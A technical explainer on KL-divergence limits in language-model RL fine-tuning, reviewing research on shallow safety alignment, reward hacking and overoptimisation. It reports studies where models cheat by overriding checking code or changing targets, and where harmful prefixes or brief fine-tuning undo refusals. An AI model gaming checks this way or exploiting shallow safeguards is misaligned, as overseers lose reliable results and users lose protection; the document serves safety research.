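If each episode causes harm between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in expected harm just as it limits the change in expected reward. With an episode KL of 0.01 nats, expected harm can increase by at most 0.071. This limit is nearly exact for an event with a probability around one half, which can rise from 50% to 57%, but it is loose for rare harm. The two-outcome inequality also holds for expected harm on this scale and gives a tighter limit when harm is rare. Expected harm that starts at one in a million can reach at most 0.010. Both bounds require a cap on harm, because without one a tiny probability of an arbitrarily bad outcome can make expected harm arbitrarily large.

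A 1% risk of harm per episode becomes a high risk over many episodes. The probability of at least one harmful episode in $n$ independent episodes is $1-(1-q)^n$, where $q$ is the risk per episode. If $q$ is one in a million, the probability over 1,000 episodes is 0.1%. One update at the limit of 0.01 nats can raise that probability to 99.995% if the limit is on the KL from old to new, or 79% if it is on the KL from new to old. For a service with a million conversations a day, the expected number of harmful ones could rise from one a day to about 10,000 under the first limit or 1,600 under the second.

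If episodes are independent, their KLs add up over the whole period of use, so 1,000 episodes at 0.01 nats each amount to 10 nats. A developer who wants to limit the risk of even one catastrophic event over a system's lifetime therefore needs a far smaller KL per episode than one who cares about the average episode.

### How one early token can decide a whole response

The sum of per-token KLs that makes up the KL of a response gives no extra weight to a token that determines what follows.

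Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time and otherwise begins with "Sure" and complies. Each response is 300 tokens long, and the first token determines whether the model complies. An update that changes only the first token's distribution can raise compliance from 0.1% to 5% with a whole-response KL of 0.046 nats from old to new, or an average of 0.00015 per token. A limit of 0.01 nats per token on average allows a KL of 3 nats over the whole response. Compliance could then rise to 95%, still with a change only to the first token's distribution.

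Real safety training has a similar structure. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. Using 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer, it measured the KL from the safety-trained model to the base model at each token of the answer. The KL was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

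Two further tests show how much depends on those tokens. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", without changing the model, the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In the opposite test, they started the safety-trained Llama model's answers with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time after five tokens and 57.0% after 40.

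Qi and colleagues offer an explanation for reinforcement learning, where the reward applies to responses the model itself writes. Once the model almost always opens with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful opening, so training has hardly any data on how to recover from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. It proves that gradients at late positions are small because a model tends to continue consistently with what it has already written. The training signal therefore concentrates on the tokens that begin the refusal.

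The concentration depends on the training method, and later papers report exceptions:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100.
- *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety with verifiable rewards, reports a high KL from the trained model to the base model throughout responses to safety prompts, and a low one on general prompts.
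- *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before it answers. The KL from the trained to the untrained model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and fades afterwards.

Qi and colleagues also deepened the safety training by fine-tuning the Llama model on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The KL from the base model rose at later tokens, and the attack with five harmful tokens succeeded only 2.8% of the time. Here a larger KL accompanied safer behaviour, so the size of the KL alone does not indicate whether a change is good or bad.

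Reinforcement learning on mathematics also changes relatively few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, SimpleRL and DAPO. SimpleRL uses GRPO, and DAPO uses a GRPO variant with a higher upper clipping bound and no reference penalty. The paper measured how far each version differed from the base model at each token position, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL that never exceeds $\ln 2$. The divergence was close to zero at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL and over 83% for DAPO. On average it was highest at the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end.

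They then let the base model write solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and replaced some of its tokens with the trained model's choices at positions where the two diverged. For SimpleRL, replacing about 38 tokens per response (3.9%) raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens into the trained model's responses removed the whole gain. For DAPO, replacing about 280 tokens raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%, and inserting 173 base-model tokens removed the gain. The inserted base-model tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader. An average over all tokens would hide most of this effect, because the few tokens that determine the result make up a small part of the average.

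### Why the KLs of many updates do not add up

Unlike ordinary distances, the KLs along a sequence of policies can add up to less than the KL from the first policy to the last. The KL from a policy that takes an action 0.1% of the time to one that takes it 99.9% of the time is 6.89 nats. With an intermediate policy that takes the action half the time, the two steps have KLs of 0.69 and 2.76 nats, for a total of 3.45. More intermediate policies reduce the total further. For small steps, the KL is proportional to the square of the step's length, so cutting a path into $n$ equal steps divides each KL by about $n^2$ and their sum by about $n$.

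The square roots of the KLs do add up. The Fisher information defines a length for each small change, $\sqrt{\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta}$, which is about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The shortest total length between two distributions is their *Fisher–Rao distance*. For an action whose probability changes from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it is

$$d = 2\left|\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{p_0}\right|.$$

From 0.1% to 99.9% this gives 3.015. An update of 0.01 nats has a length of $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.141$, so the change should take $3.015/0.141 \approx 21.3$ updates. Direct calculation with the exact KL from old to new confirms the estimate:

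| Updates of 0.01 nats | Probability of the action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 15 | 81% |
| 20 | 98.8% |
| 21 | 99.75% |
| 22 | above 99.9% |

The KLs of the 22 updates sum to at most 0.22 nats, about a thirtieth of the KL from the first policy to the last. The number of updates is the same if the limit is on the KL from the new policy to the old. Starting from a probability of one in a million also takes 22 updates if the limit is on the KL from old to new, because the first update alone can raise the probability to 1%.

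The Fisher–Rao distance between any two distributions over a finite set of outcomes is at most $\pi$, however many outcomes there are. About 22 updates of 0.01 nats can therefore turn almost any next-token distribution into almost any other. The same holds for distributions over whole responses, so even a limit of 0.01 nats per response does not prevent large changes over many updates. The number of updates needed grows only with $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the limit per update. Reducing the limit a hundredfold, to 0.0001 nats, therefore increases the number of updates only about tenfold, to 222.

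The distance can also be used to measure how fast an observed change was. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples, using supervised learning rather than PPO. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The Fisher–Rao distance between those two rates is 2.19, so the whole-response KL must have averaged at least about 0.07 nats per step. Under a strict limit of 0.01 nats per update, the same change would have taken at least 16 updates. The limit would have given a developer more time to notice the change but would not have prevented it.

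### Steady drift and random walks

The figure of 22 assumes that every update uses the full limit and moves in the same direction. In that case, the length of the total change grows in proportion to the number of updates $n$, and the KL from the first policy to the last is roughly $n^2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the KL of each update. Updates in unrelated directions partly cancel, so the expected squared length grows only in proportion to $n$, and the KL is roughly $n\delta$. After 100 updates of 0.0001 nats each, the KL is about 1 nat if the updates share a direction and about 0.01 nats if their directions are unrelated.

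Over many updates, noise in the sampled rewards adds a random walk to the policy's movement, and a consistent preference in the reward adds drift. In PPO runs with no reference penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL from the current policy to the initial one grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Steady drift would produce this pattern, but so could updates that grew during training. Meng and colleagues followed a DAPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the model's divergence from the base model increased throughout training. The increase was fastest at the upper percentiles, so the change became concentrated on a small share of tokens.

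A developer who watches only the per-update KL cannot distinguish the two cases, because the KL can be identical at every step in both. To tell them apart, the developer has to compare the current policy with an earlier one, as a penalty on total drift does. Even with that comparison, the early part of the drift toward a rare harmful action can be hard to detect, because the action's probability can rise from one in a million to 1% while adding only 0.01 nats to the KL.

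### Do small steps make unexpected strategies unlikely?

Some people in AI safety see the history of policy optimisation as a reason for optimism. Early game-playing systems often found bizarre ways to score highly, such as exploiting a bug in the simulator. Later methods, from the natural gradient to TRPO, PPO and GRPO, reinforce actions that the policy already takes and try to limit how far each update moves the action probabilities. They argue that a model rewarded for ordinary solutions should not suddenly adopt an extreme one that could earn more reward, unless something similar has already worked for it. On this view, research aimed at better performance has also produced a safety benefit. Its proponents grant that the benefit is incomplete, since extreme solutions are less likely but still possible, and ideally the methods would limit changes in outcomes rather than in actions.

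*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) considers tasks where each response is either rewarded or not. Sampling from a policy and keeping only the rewarded responses gives the always-successful policy with the smallest KL from itself to the original. The paper proves that policy-gradient training converges to the closest such policy that the model can represent. The proof assumes that the set of representable policies is convex, which is not true for neural networks. In experiments with language models, methods that trained on the model's own samples reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL than methods that trained on fixed outside data.

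Staying close to the old policy favours whichever rewarded behaviour was already more common, and on hard tasks this may be cheating. The closest policy that always earns the reward keeps only the rewarded responses and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. If the old policy solves a task honestly 20% of the time and cheats successfully 0.01% of the time, this closest policy cheats 0.05% of the time. On a harder task, where the honest success rate is one in a million and the cheating rate is still 0.01%, it cheats 99% of the time.

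Token-level evidence also supports the argument only partly. Meng and colleagues looked at the positions where the trained and base models clearly diverged. Under DAPO, only about 5% of the trained model's top choices at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, and under SimpleRL almost none did. The trained models therefore mostly chose tokens that were already plausible. But a model can arrive at a very unusual plan without choosing any unusual token, because the probabilities of successive choices multiply. Ten choices with a probability of 20% each make a sequence with a probability of about one in ten million.

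A common reply to the argument is that KL penalties keep the text fluent but may do little to restrain long-term plans, and that a model can write pages of sensible prose that lead to cheating. This fits the early-token arithmetic, since a plan can change at a few positions while the sentences that carry it out remain ordinary.

*Reward hacking*, in which a model earns the training reward without doing the intended task, allows a more direct test. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or edit either file so that the check passed. The training reward depended on the check, and the researchers separately measured whether the answer was correct.

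Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, as the argument from small steps would predict. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated, but several learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, ended up cheating 96% of the time. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero even after seeing the same examples. The fine-tuned Qwen model cheated by overriding the checking code, as some of the examples had done, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the target number to one it could reach.

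The experiment suggests that the main protection comes from which strategies a policy samples, rather than from the size of each step. In a run of 1,000 updates with 512 responses each, a strategy with a constant probability of one in a million has a 40% chance of appearing at least once. One with a probability of one in 10,000 will appear about 51 times, and training can reinforce it each time it earns a reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) accordingly uses how often the starting policy produces a trick and how often an automated judge accepts it to predict which tricks will come to fool the judge during training.

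A low starting rate of hacking is still a poor guide to when hacking will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point than policies that hacked less. With the same starting policy, the timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking reach that point sooner. So did using more responses per problem, as one would expect if discovery depends on sampling.

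The argument from small steps is strongest for a strategy that needs several improbable actions before it earns any reward. If three actions each have a probability of one in a thousand, the full sequence has a probability of one in a billion and will almost certainly never appear in training. But if each action earns some reward by itself, training can make the actions common one at a time, and the full sequence then becomes common too. Every update can stay within the KL limit.

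## What does a penalty towards a fixed reference model add?

Training can end up far from where it started even if each update is limited, since about 22 updates of 0.01 nats can turn almost any policy into almost any other. A penalty on the KL from the reference model discourages total drift, most strongly towards behaviour that the reference model almost never shows. But a large enough reward outweighs the penalty, and the protection depends on how good the reference model is.

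### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

To find the best policy, Lambert multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

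Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$\beta\ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is a constant, and the KL is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

The penalty limits the policy's total drift from the reference model. It subtracts $\beta K$ from the score of a policy that is $K$ nats from the reference, so that policy can outscore the reference only if its reward is at least $\beta K$ higher. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy that outscores the reference is more than $1/\beta$ nats away. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common $\beta$ in training on checkable answers, which makes the limit 25 nats per response.

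That is a loose limit. Suppose one behaviour earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The optimal policy shows the behaviour at these rates:

| Probability under the reference | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.27% | 96% | above 99.9% |
| One in a million | below 0.001% | 2.2% | above 99.9% |
| One in a billion | below 0.001% | 0.002% | 98.6% |
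| One in a trillion | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 6.7% |

At $\beta = 0.04$ the penalty restrains only behaviour that is extraordinarily rare under the reference model.

The penalty discourages a policy from adopting new behaviours much more than from dropping existing ones. A policy that drops a behaviour the reference model shows with probability $p$, and otherwise stays the same, has a KL of $-\ln(1-p)$ from the reference. If the reference model refuses a request 99% of the time, dropping the refusals gives a KL of 4.6 nats, which is a penalty of 0.18 units of reward at $\beta = 0.04$.

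### Hacks that earn as much as honest solutions

The optimum also fixes the ratio between any two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}.$$

When a hack and an honest solution earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. The ratio is also unchanged in the policy closest to the reference model that always earns the reward. This holds for every $\beta$, so a stronger penalty makes hacks and honest solutions rarer by the same factor. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this known result as their baseline for reward hacking in *Wrong the Same Way*.

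Actual training departs from this baseline because the same parameters are used for many prompts. Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%, because lowering an answer's probability on the problems that rejected it also lowered its probability on the problem that accepted it. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16% and ranged from 2% to 56% across runs. With GRPO, the share rose by 66 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong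 answer.

A penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference model, which did not always help. With separate wrong answers, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed the drop in hacking and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps against hacks only if the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach without the penalty. The experiment is tiny, and the researchers planted the wrong answers through supervised training, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown.

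### How training code estimates the penalty

Training code estimates the reference KL from sampled tokens, usually with one of two formulas. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token, they are

$$\text{K1} = -\ln r, \qquad \text{K3} = r - 1 - \ln r.$$

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) traces K1 to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, and K3 to DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO. In the earlier two-action example, where the probabilities of A and B change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, K1 is −0.118 for a sample of A and 0.693 for a sample of B. K3 is 0.007 for A and 0.193 for B. Both average 0.044 nats, the true KL from the new policy to the reference, but K3 is never negative and varies less here.

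An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. The parameters affect the KL both by changing each token's log-ratio and by changing which tokens the policy samples. If the code adds the estimate to the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the effect on log-ratios. If the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, the policy gradient captures only the effect on sampling. *A Comedy of Estimators* worked out the gradient for each combination of estimator and placement, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

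| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of $\beta$ |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| K3 in the loss | That of the per-token KL from reference to new | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on the average gradient and only adds noise, because the average score vector is zero, a fact also used with the Fisher matrix. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that in diffusion language models, which generate text by gradual refinement, the KL estimate fell far below zero and the gradients grew out of control.

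GRPO puts K3 in the loss, which trains stably but reverses the direction of the KL. This weakens the penalty on tokens the reference almost never picks, where it would matter most for safety. Suppose $\beta = 0.04$ and the only token with a reward of 1 has a reference probability of one in a trillion, while every other token earns 0. With the KL from new to reference, the optimal policy picks the rewarded token 6.7% of the time. With the KL from reference to new, it picks that token about 96% of the time, even if the reference probability is zero. Training would still have to sample the token before it could reinforce it.

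The correct version, with K1 in the reward, also scored better. At $\beta = 0.05$, it beat K3 in the loss on Qwen2.5-7B by 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain, both in relative terms. For the Llama model, the gain was larger on mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, says that nearly every GRPO implementation gets this wrong and advises putting the KL in the reward.

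### Do current recipes keep the penalty?

RLHF on human preferences usually keeps the penalty, while many recipes for reasoning models weaken it, change the reference model during training or, like DAPO, drop the penalty. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list DeepSeek's recipes and ProRL among those that keep a penalty but periodically reset the reference to a recent policy. They interpret the squared-loss method behind the Kimi models as doing the same implicitly.

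Resetting removes the limit on total drift. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$ again, so after $k$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{kR(y)/\beta}.$$

Resetting the reference to the current policy after each of $k$ rounds of training leads to the same optimum as keeping the reference fixed with a penalty $k$ times weaker. For example, consider a rewarded behaviour that the initial policy shows one time in a million. At $\beta = 1$, a fixed reference keeps its frequency below 0.001%, but after 14 rounds with resets, the policy shows it 55% of the time.

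Developers reset the reference because a fixed one can slow or stall learning. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response with a probability of at least one in six, yet ordinary policy-gradient training makes that response exponentially rare before recovering it. The average reward rises throughout the decline. A penalty towards the base model does not prevent the decline, because any penalty weak enough to allow near-optimal reward is too weak to stop it. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause, but it shows only that such a decline can happen. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in each round, and they prove that several idealised algorithms then learn efficiently.

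Resets can also help against flawed rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a fixed reference whose $\beta$ shrank on a matching schedule. In theory both methods have the same optimum in every round, but the runs with resets did better. The paper attributes this to each reset keeping the policy near a region where the reward model has so far been reliable.

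The penalty can also stabilise training. Large training systems often generate responses with a policy several updates old. *A Comedy of Estimators* trained models with delays of 5 to 20 updates and found that a penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ stabilised runs that were otherwise unstable, provided the estimator was K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

### True reward rises, then falls

The penalty's main purpose in RLHF is to limit *overoptimisation*, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the quality that people care about falls. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this with a large reward model in the role of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimised policies against the proxies. With $d$ as the square root of the KL from the new policy to the initial one, the true reward followed

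$$d\,(a - b\,d) \ \text{ for best-of-}n \text{ sampling}, \qquad d\,(a - b\ln d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given KL but gave no measurable improvement in the true reward, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. The researchers warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

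Stopping early can still help a lot. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts and used a larger language model to compare its summaries with human ones. They ran PPO with an ordinary reward model and with a "pessimistic" one, which they made by fine-tuning the ordinary model to give lower scores to the responses it rated highest while still predicting the human preferences in the data.

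| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The model won 25.6% of comparisons before PPO. With the ordinary reward model, it clearly improved with the penalty and collapsed without it, which is strong evidence for using the penalty. But the best result came from a policy whose KL from the reference was 114 nats. A large KL is dangerous when the reward model is wrong about unfamiliar responses, and the pessimistic reward model made fewer such mistakes.

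If so, a penalty on every response is wasteful. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained image generators and penalised only images that the proxy ranked much higher than two other reward models did. Penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a small KL guarantees a good outcome when the reward is slightly wrong. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error. The answer depends on whether $X$ is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability that $X$ exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

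If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL. The proof raises the probability of rewards above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average. Suppose rewards exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy. Raising the share of responses with rewards above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL of 0.02 nats. Raising the share with rewards above one million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a KL of 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, $e^{-t}$, either change would have a KL of about 10 nats.

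The new policy behaves like the reference in almost every response, so if utility is light-tailed, average utility hardly changes and all the extra reward comes from error in the reward. The theorem therefore describes training that fails to raise utility meaningfully, and it implies serious harm only if the rare high-reward responses are catastrophic.

The penalty works if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility. The weight $e^{U/\beta}$ in the formula for the optimum then splits into the factors $e^{X/\beta}$ and $e^{V/\beta}$, so the optimal policy favours high utility just as it would without error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility has no upper bound, average utility grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks.

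They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's rewards were roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. On random tokens, the Pythia model's rewards were also roughly normal, while the results for Starling were ambiguous. An automated search for high-reward text also failed to find a way to raise the average reward substantially at low KL. A policy that produced the search's best text 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

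Several caveats apply, most of which the paper raises itself:

- The search covered a minute fraction of possible texts, so the tails could be heavier than they looked.
- The dangerous low-KL policies exist, but training need not find them. Ordinary training would more likely increase both reward and KL.
- A bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail. For a checker that returns 0 or 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain from 0.02 nats to 0.1. But bounding a reward can distort it, as it would for a trading system whose real profits have heavy tails.
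- Error and utility are probably not independent in practice.

The last caveat may explain why policies overoptimise even light-tailed reward models. If errors average zero at every level of utility but are large only for mediocre responses, selecting for an extremely high proxy reward selects mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

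### A reference model that only imitates people

Even a perfect KL limit keeps a policy close only to the reference model, which is an imitation of people, pre-trained to predict what they write. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a policy that stays close to an imitation of trusted people also stays close to the people themselves.

A small KL from a policy to an imitator of trusted people does not guarantee a small KL from the policy to the people themselves, because KL does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the people never take some action, but the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time because its training data could not rule it out. The KL from the people to the imitator is only 0.005 nats. A policy whose KL to the imitator is 0.01 nats can take the action 1.8% of the time, and its KL to the people is then infinite. Training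 the imitator reduces the KL from the people to the imitator, but the guarantee would transfer only if the imitator never overestimated what people might do.

A theorem in the paper shows how much a policy could exploit this in unfamiliar situations. The reference policy in the theorem uses *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and halves an explanation's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. For every explanation of how the trusted people act, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ happens and then predicts reward-maximising actions. If the second explanation's program is $n$ bits longer, it has at least $2^{-n}$ times the weight of the first. No amount of data from before $E$ can distinguish the two. After $E$, a near-optimal reward-maximising policy therefore has a KL of at most about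 $0.69n$ nats from the reference policy.

The bound covers the system's whole remaining lifetime, however long that is. If the switch took 1,000 bits to describe, the bound would be 693 nats. That is far more than developers would allow for one response, but 70,000 responses at 0.01 nats each would add up to it. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and the paper proves that these run out extraordinarily slowly.

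The assumptions are strong, because Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute and real language models only loosely resemble it. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists but does not show that PPO would find it. The conclusion that the policy is dangerous also depends on a separate argument that near-maximal reward usually requires bad behaviour.

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. They first tried PPO with an ordinary KL penalty but could not tune it. Either the penalty stopped restraining the policy once it had found a high-reward strategy, or the policy learned nothing. They then switched to a network that enforced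 a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

With 20 nats of KL, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. Most of the KL came from the first few silences. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts with Mixtral's own and preferred the trained teacher in only 15.3% of cases at 10 nats and 11.3% at 20 nats.

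Under a KL limit of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference model does with a probability of one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the policy's behaviour was probably further from that of people than from Mixtral's. When episodes were longer but the total limit was the same, the policy was silent about as often at 10 nats and more often at 20, although the KL per token was lower. The limits were not especially tight, at 0.04 to 0.08 nats per token, and the result was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch, with little KL divergence, to a simple pattern that the reference then continues, but not the claim that such patterns appear because they maximise reward.

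Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to total variation distance for this purpose. A limit on total variation lets the policy move probability to the reward-maximising action even if the reference would never take it, while a finite KL from the new policy to the reference rules out actions the reference never takes.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model. A *pessimistic* imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. As long as the set contains the true model, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, so any KL limit relative to the imitator also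 holds relative to the people. A large enough set contains the true model with high probability, and requests for help become rare over time. No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble of ordinary models where a mistake could be catastrophic.

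## Does a small KL on training data limit change on other inputs?

A small KL on training data does not by itself limit how much a policy changes on other inputs. Both the KL and the Fisher matrix are averages over the states that the old policy visits in training, so states it never visits don't affect either. The same is true of the reference penalty, which training code computes on the same responses. How much the policy changes on other inputs depends on how the network's parameters connect them to the training data. Reinforcement learning on narrow tasks has often left a model's other abilities almost intact, but this seems to be mainly because the model trains on its own responses, not because a KL limits the change.

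### A training Fisher matrix and a safety Fisher matrix

If a policy were a lookup table with a separate entry for each state, training on one prompt would leave every other prompt alone. A neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. To follow an update beyond the training data, we need two Fisher matrices, which average the same outer products of score vectors over different states:

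$$F_{\text{train}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{training}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[u u^\top\big], \qquad F_{\text{safe}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{safety}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[u u^\top\big].$$

The safety states come from prompts where refusal or honesty is at stake, together with the old policy's own responses to them. For a small update, the KL from old to new is about $\tfrac12 \Delta\theta^\top F_{\text{train}} \Delta\theta$ on the training prompts and $\tfrac12 \Delta\theta^\top F_{\text{safe}} \Delta\theta$ on the safety prompts. A trust region limits only the first. The second can be larger by the factor

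$$\frac{\Delta\theta^\top F_{\text{safe}}\, \Delta\theta}{\Delta\theta^\top F_{\text{train}}\, \Delta\theta},$$

which depends on the direction of the update and has no general upper limit. In some directions the denominator can be zero while the numerator is positive.

A policy with two weights is enough to show the effect. It chooses between two actions and gives the first a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. On the training input $(1, 0)$, the actions are two ordinary answers, each with probability 0.5. On the safety input $(10, 1)$, the first action is a refusal, with probability 0.95. The weights are therefore $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 2.94$. Suppose training favours the second answer and lowers $w_1$ by 0.2.

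| | Training input | Safety input |
|---|---|---|
| Change in $z$ | −0.2 | −2 |
| Probability of the first action | 0.50 to 0.45 | 0.95 to 0.72 |
| KL, old to new (nats) | 0.005 | 0.177 |

The update uses half of TRPO's limit of 0.01 nats, yet the policy now complies with 28% of these harmful requests instead of 5%. The two matrices are

$$F_{\text{train}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F_{\text{safe}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.75 & 0.475 \\ 0.475 & 0.0475 \end{pmatrix},$$

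so a step in $w_1$ should have 19 times as much KL on the safety input as on the training input. The true factor is about 36, because the quadratic form understates the KL when a rare action, here compliance, becomes more common.

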